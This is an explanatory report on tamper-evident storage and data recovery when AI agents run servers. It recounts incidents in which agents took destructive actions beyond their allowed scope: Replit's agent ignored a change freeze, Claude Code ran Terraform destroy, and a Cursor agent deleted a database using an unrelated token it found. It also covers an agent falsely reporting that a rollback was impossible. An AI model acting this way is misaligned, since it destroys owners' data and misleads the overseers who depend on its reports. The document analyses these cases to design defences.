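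| Estimated start | State after recovery | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Day 7, noon | Clean | Three more days of honest work, or up to 60 gigabytes of writes |
| Day 10, just before noon | Clean | Up to about an hour of honest work |
| Day 13, noon | Contains three days of the intruder's changes | The intruder may still have a way in |

Estimating the time of an intrusion too early does less harm than estimating it too late. In the S4 experiment, going back six days instead of two took only 74 seconds longer. The lost work remains in the history for a while, so users can ask for individual files, including the version from just before the intruder touched them. The administrator has to check these files before anyone opens them. For a database, a tool could compare the contents with the database's own log of operations and find changes that bypassed the normal interface.

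If an administrator estimates that an intrusion began later than it did, the mistake can become impossible to correct. Suppose the intruder replaced a system program on day 10, and the administrator restores the state from day 13, which includes the false program. Under a 40-day lock, the genuine program stays protected until day 50. An administrator who discovers the mistake on day 45 will still find the genuine program on the drive, but by day 55 the system may have overwritten it.

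When the evidence is unclear, Rosenblum and colleagues suggest restoring the system to several possible times and checking each result. The administrator could start with the latest, compare its system programs with the publishers' hashes, and move back if any differ. Copying the history to a separate disk beforehand is worthwhile because the search can then continue after the locks expire.

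## Applying the checks to a machine run by an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands itself, for example to edit files or call a cloud service. A store receives these commands in the same form as those from any other program or user. An agent with root access is therefore a privileged program, and the five degrees of compromise apply to it as they do to an intruder.

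Most guarantees carry over unchanged. WORM tape, S4's detection window, Timelock Drive's locks and compliance-mode retention dates protect existing data whatever the adversary wants.

Three assumptions need checking again:

- *An honest period comes first.* If an agent has run the server since installation, there may be no earlier entries for a sealing scheme such as SealFS to protect, and an agent that set up the sealing has had access to the starting keys. A person should do this setup before the agent gets any access.
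- *The host's software worked until the intrusion.* Timelock Drive relies on this for its versioning program, which an agent could break by accident while updating it.
- *The adversary fears discovery.* Tamper evidence may deter a dishonest executive, but it does nothing to prevent a mistaken deletion.

Recovery may be easier in one respect, because an agent's task usually has a known starting time and an administrator can restore the state from just before it. The starting time should come from a machine the agent does not manage.

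### Deletions in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, an agent from the programming platform Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building with it. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had full access to the database, which was shared between testing and live use.

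The data survived in Replit's rollback system, which keeps earlier states of a project. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent wrongly said a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. SaaStr describes the agent's behaviour as attempted concealment, but its account also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollback. Ignorance would explain the false report at least as well.

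The database would have had to reject the deletion, which was possible only if the agent's account lacked permission to change live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate the development and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses another.

In the next case, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the agent Claude Code in February 2026 to move a website to a shared account on Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes the cloud resources listed in a state file. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began to create everything a second time. While the agent was removing the duplicates, Grigorev copied the old state file across. The agent loaded it and ran Terraform's destroy command, which deleted the resources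 listed there. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the small setup mistake of leaving the state file on the old computer.

The deleted resources included the live database of DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic snapshots. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, says that AWS support found a snapshot that customers could not see. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table had 1,943,200 rows.

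To prevent the deletion, AWS's database service would have had to reject the command. The service offers deletion protection, which Grigorev switched on afterwards, but a command can switch it off again. Like the append-only attribute on a Linux file, it prevents accidents and little else. Grigorev also made backups that Terraform does not manage and set up a nightly job that restores the latest automated backup and runs a query on it. The job is worth copying because it tests whether the backup can be restored and queried, not just whether it exists.

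In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on the test system of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. It ran into a credential error and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that one call deleted the live database and the backups in the same volume in nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could still reach was three months old.

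Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it restored the data within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands, should have blocked the deletion. Railway's dashboard already held every volume deletion for 48 hours so that users could undo it. But the API deleted volumes immediately, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account. Railway has since added the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

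Later reports give less detail. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026. The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge* lost the finished edit of a season in October. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, but the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". In November, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago.

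| Case | What the owner lost | What survived | What would have had to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database | Earlier state in the rollback system | The database's access controls |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Live database, visible snapshots and network | A snapshot that only AWS could reach | AWS's database service |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and the backups beside it | Railway's offsite backups | Railway's API |
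| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Production database | Part of the data, in backups | The database's access controls |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 (cause disputed) | Finished edit; the backup system also failed | Raw footage | The production server's file permissions |
| Law professor, November 2026 | Lecture notes and syllabus | Copies in Dropbox, a file-syncing service | The computer's file permissions |

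No component blocked the deletion in any of these cases. Owners who recovered their data did so from a copy that the deletion had not reached. A compliance-mode lock would have protected the backups in the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, because both agents used valid credentials and ordinary delete commands.

All six cases are conspicuous deletions, which may reflect what people notice more than what agents do. An owner whose website has vanished finds out within hours, but a wrong figure in an old record can go unnoticed for years. The accounts also come largely from owners and vendors with reputations to defend.

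### Valid credentials for the store

An intruder on the host usually has to steal the store's credentials. An agent often has them from the start because it needs them to install software or manage backups. It can also find other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did. An agent that can read the whole disk effectively holds every password and token stored there.

The PocketOS token was meant only for managing web domains. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one kind of operation or one environment. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process made the broadest token the easiest to create. Both may be right, since a token limited to one project could presumably still delete that project's volumes. A credential's name or purpose does not show what it can do. An administrator can check whether any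 credential on the host can delete volumes by creating a test volume and trying to delete it with each one.

The test should cover every route to the store. At Railway, a deletion could be undone if it was made through the dashboard but not if it was made through the API, which an agent will normally use. Someone who had tested only the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that every deletion was reversible.

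Railway's 48-hour delay is in effect a short detection window. It suits accidents like the PocketOS deletion, which somebody notices quickly, although that deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday. The delay would not help if nobody noticed a deletion for a week. A buyer should also ask whether the token that starts a deletion can end the delay early.

Crane wants every destructive command to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, for example by text message or e-mail. This works only if the agent has no access to the phone or the mailbox. Similarly, a rule that two administrators must approve a deletion fails if the agent can use both accounts. With a store that allows no early deletion, such as a bucket locked in compliance mode, the only credentials that must be kept from the agent are those that can close the account.

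### Writing in volume

Agents work quickly and without breaks. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a September 2026 allegation about Claude Code. The rate in the title is about 466 files a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to have stopped much of it. If the files averaged one megabyte, they would have taken up 48 gigabytes of a versioned store's history, more than two days of writes on the example server.

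Ordinary work can damage the history more than one accident can. If an agent rebuilds software and reloads test databases every night, raising the example server's daily writes from 20 to 100 gigabytes, the server's 40-day window shrinks to eight days. This may not trigger any alarm for hostile behaviour, because the agent has done nothing wrong.

The throttling that Strunk and colleagues proposed works less well with an agent, because its legitimate work comes in bursts and a strict limit would interrupt it constantly. Under a looser limit of ten times the normal rate, an agent could still shorten the history to four days, which is long enough to notice a missing database but too short to notice a quiet change to a configuration file. The owner should set the size of the history from the agent's measured writes, not from the machine's write rate before the agent was in use.

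Backup systems that keep a fixed number of copies have the same weakness. If a system keeps the last 30 backups and the agent makes one before each change, 30 changes in an afternoon will replace every backup from before that afternoon. Copies with a fixed retention date do not have this problem.

### Misleading entries in a genuine log

An append-only store preserves false entries too. Unlike an intruder's forgeries, an agent's wrong entries may begin on its first day and be mixed in with thousands of correct ones.

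The cases show how a log can mislead without any tampering. Replit's agent reported that recovery was impossible when it was not. In the DataTalks.Club case, Claude Code said that destroying the resources through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler, and Grigorev took this to mean the duplicates. A log of the agent's messages would have preserved both statements, and a reader who relied on it would have been wrong about both.

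The PocketOS agent's written explanation, which Crane presents as a confession, lists the rules the agent had broken, and parts of it fit the known facts. But the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The command that reached Railway is much better evidence of what the agent did.

Records made by other components also helped recovery. AWS's event list still showed that a backup had run at 2 a.m., although the backup had disappeared from Grigorev's console. The rental firms rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails, which PocketOS's agent could not reach. These systems served purposes other than checking on an agent, so an agent's mistake was unlikely to affect them.

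These records also don't always show whether an agent or a person acted. Railway's API treated the agent's call like one from a person or a script, because all of them can use the same token. The log of such a service shows which token was used, but not who or what used it. If the agent has its own credentials, someone reading the log can distinguish its actions from its owner's. In the Swedish television case, a log like that, kept on another machine, might have settled whether an agent or a person deleted the season.

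### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and systems that form part of products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A general coding agent that maintains a course website would probably not qualify.

For high-risk systems, three articles matter:

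- *Article 12* requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the log must also cover the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.
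- *Article 19* requires providers, the companies that develop or market the system, to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the wording, which singles out data-protection law as a possible exception.
- *Article 26(6)* sets a six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, as the appliedAI Institute summarises it.

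None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The retention duties cover the same systems and follow the same timetable.

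Article 12 does not mention tampering, and the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment did not change the article. Articles 13 and 15 are more relevant. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can properly collect and store the logs. Article 15's general requirement is for an appropriate level of cybersecurity. It does not name the logs, but a strict regulator might extend it to them.

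The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order an operator to retain data and documents. The text on EUR-Lex limits this power to systems the Office supervises, such as those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An operator who disobeys risks a fine. But the order does not govern what kind of store must hold the material.

A log file that the AI system could edit would seem to satisfy the wording of Article 12 of the EU AI Act. The SEC's Rule 17a-4, by contrast, requires either WORM storage or a full audit trail of changes. A company that needs to rely on its agent's logs therefore has to add the protection itself. It may also need to keep the logs for longer than the six-month minimum, since the average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 393 days.
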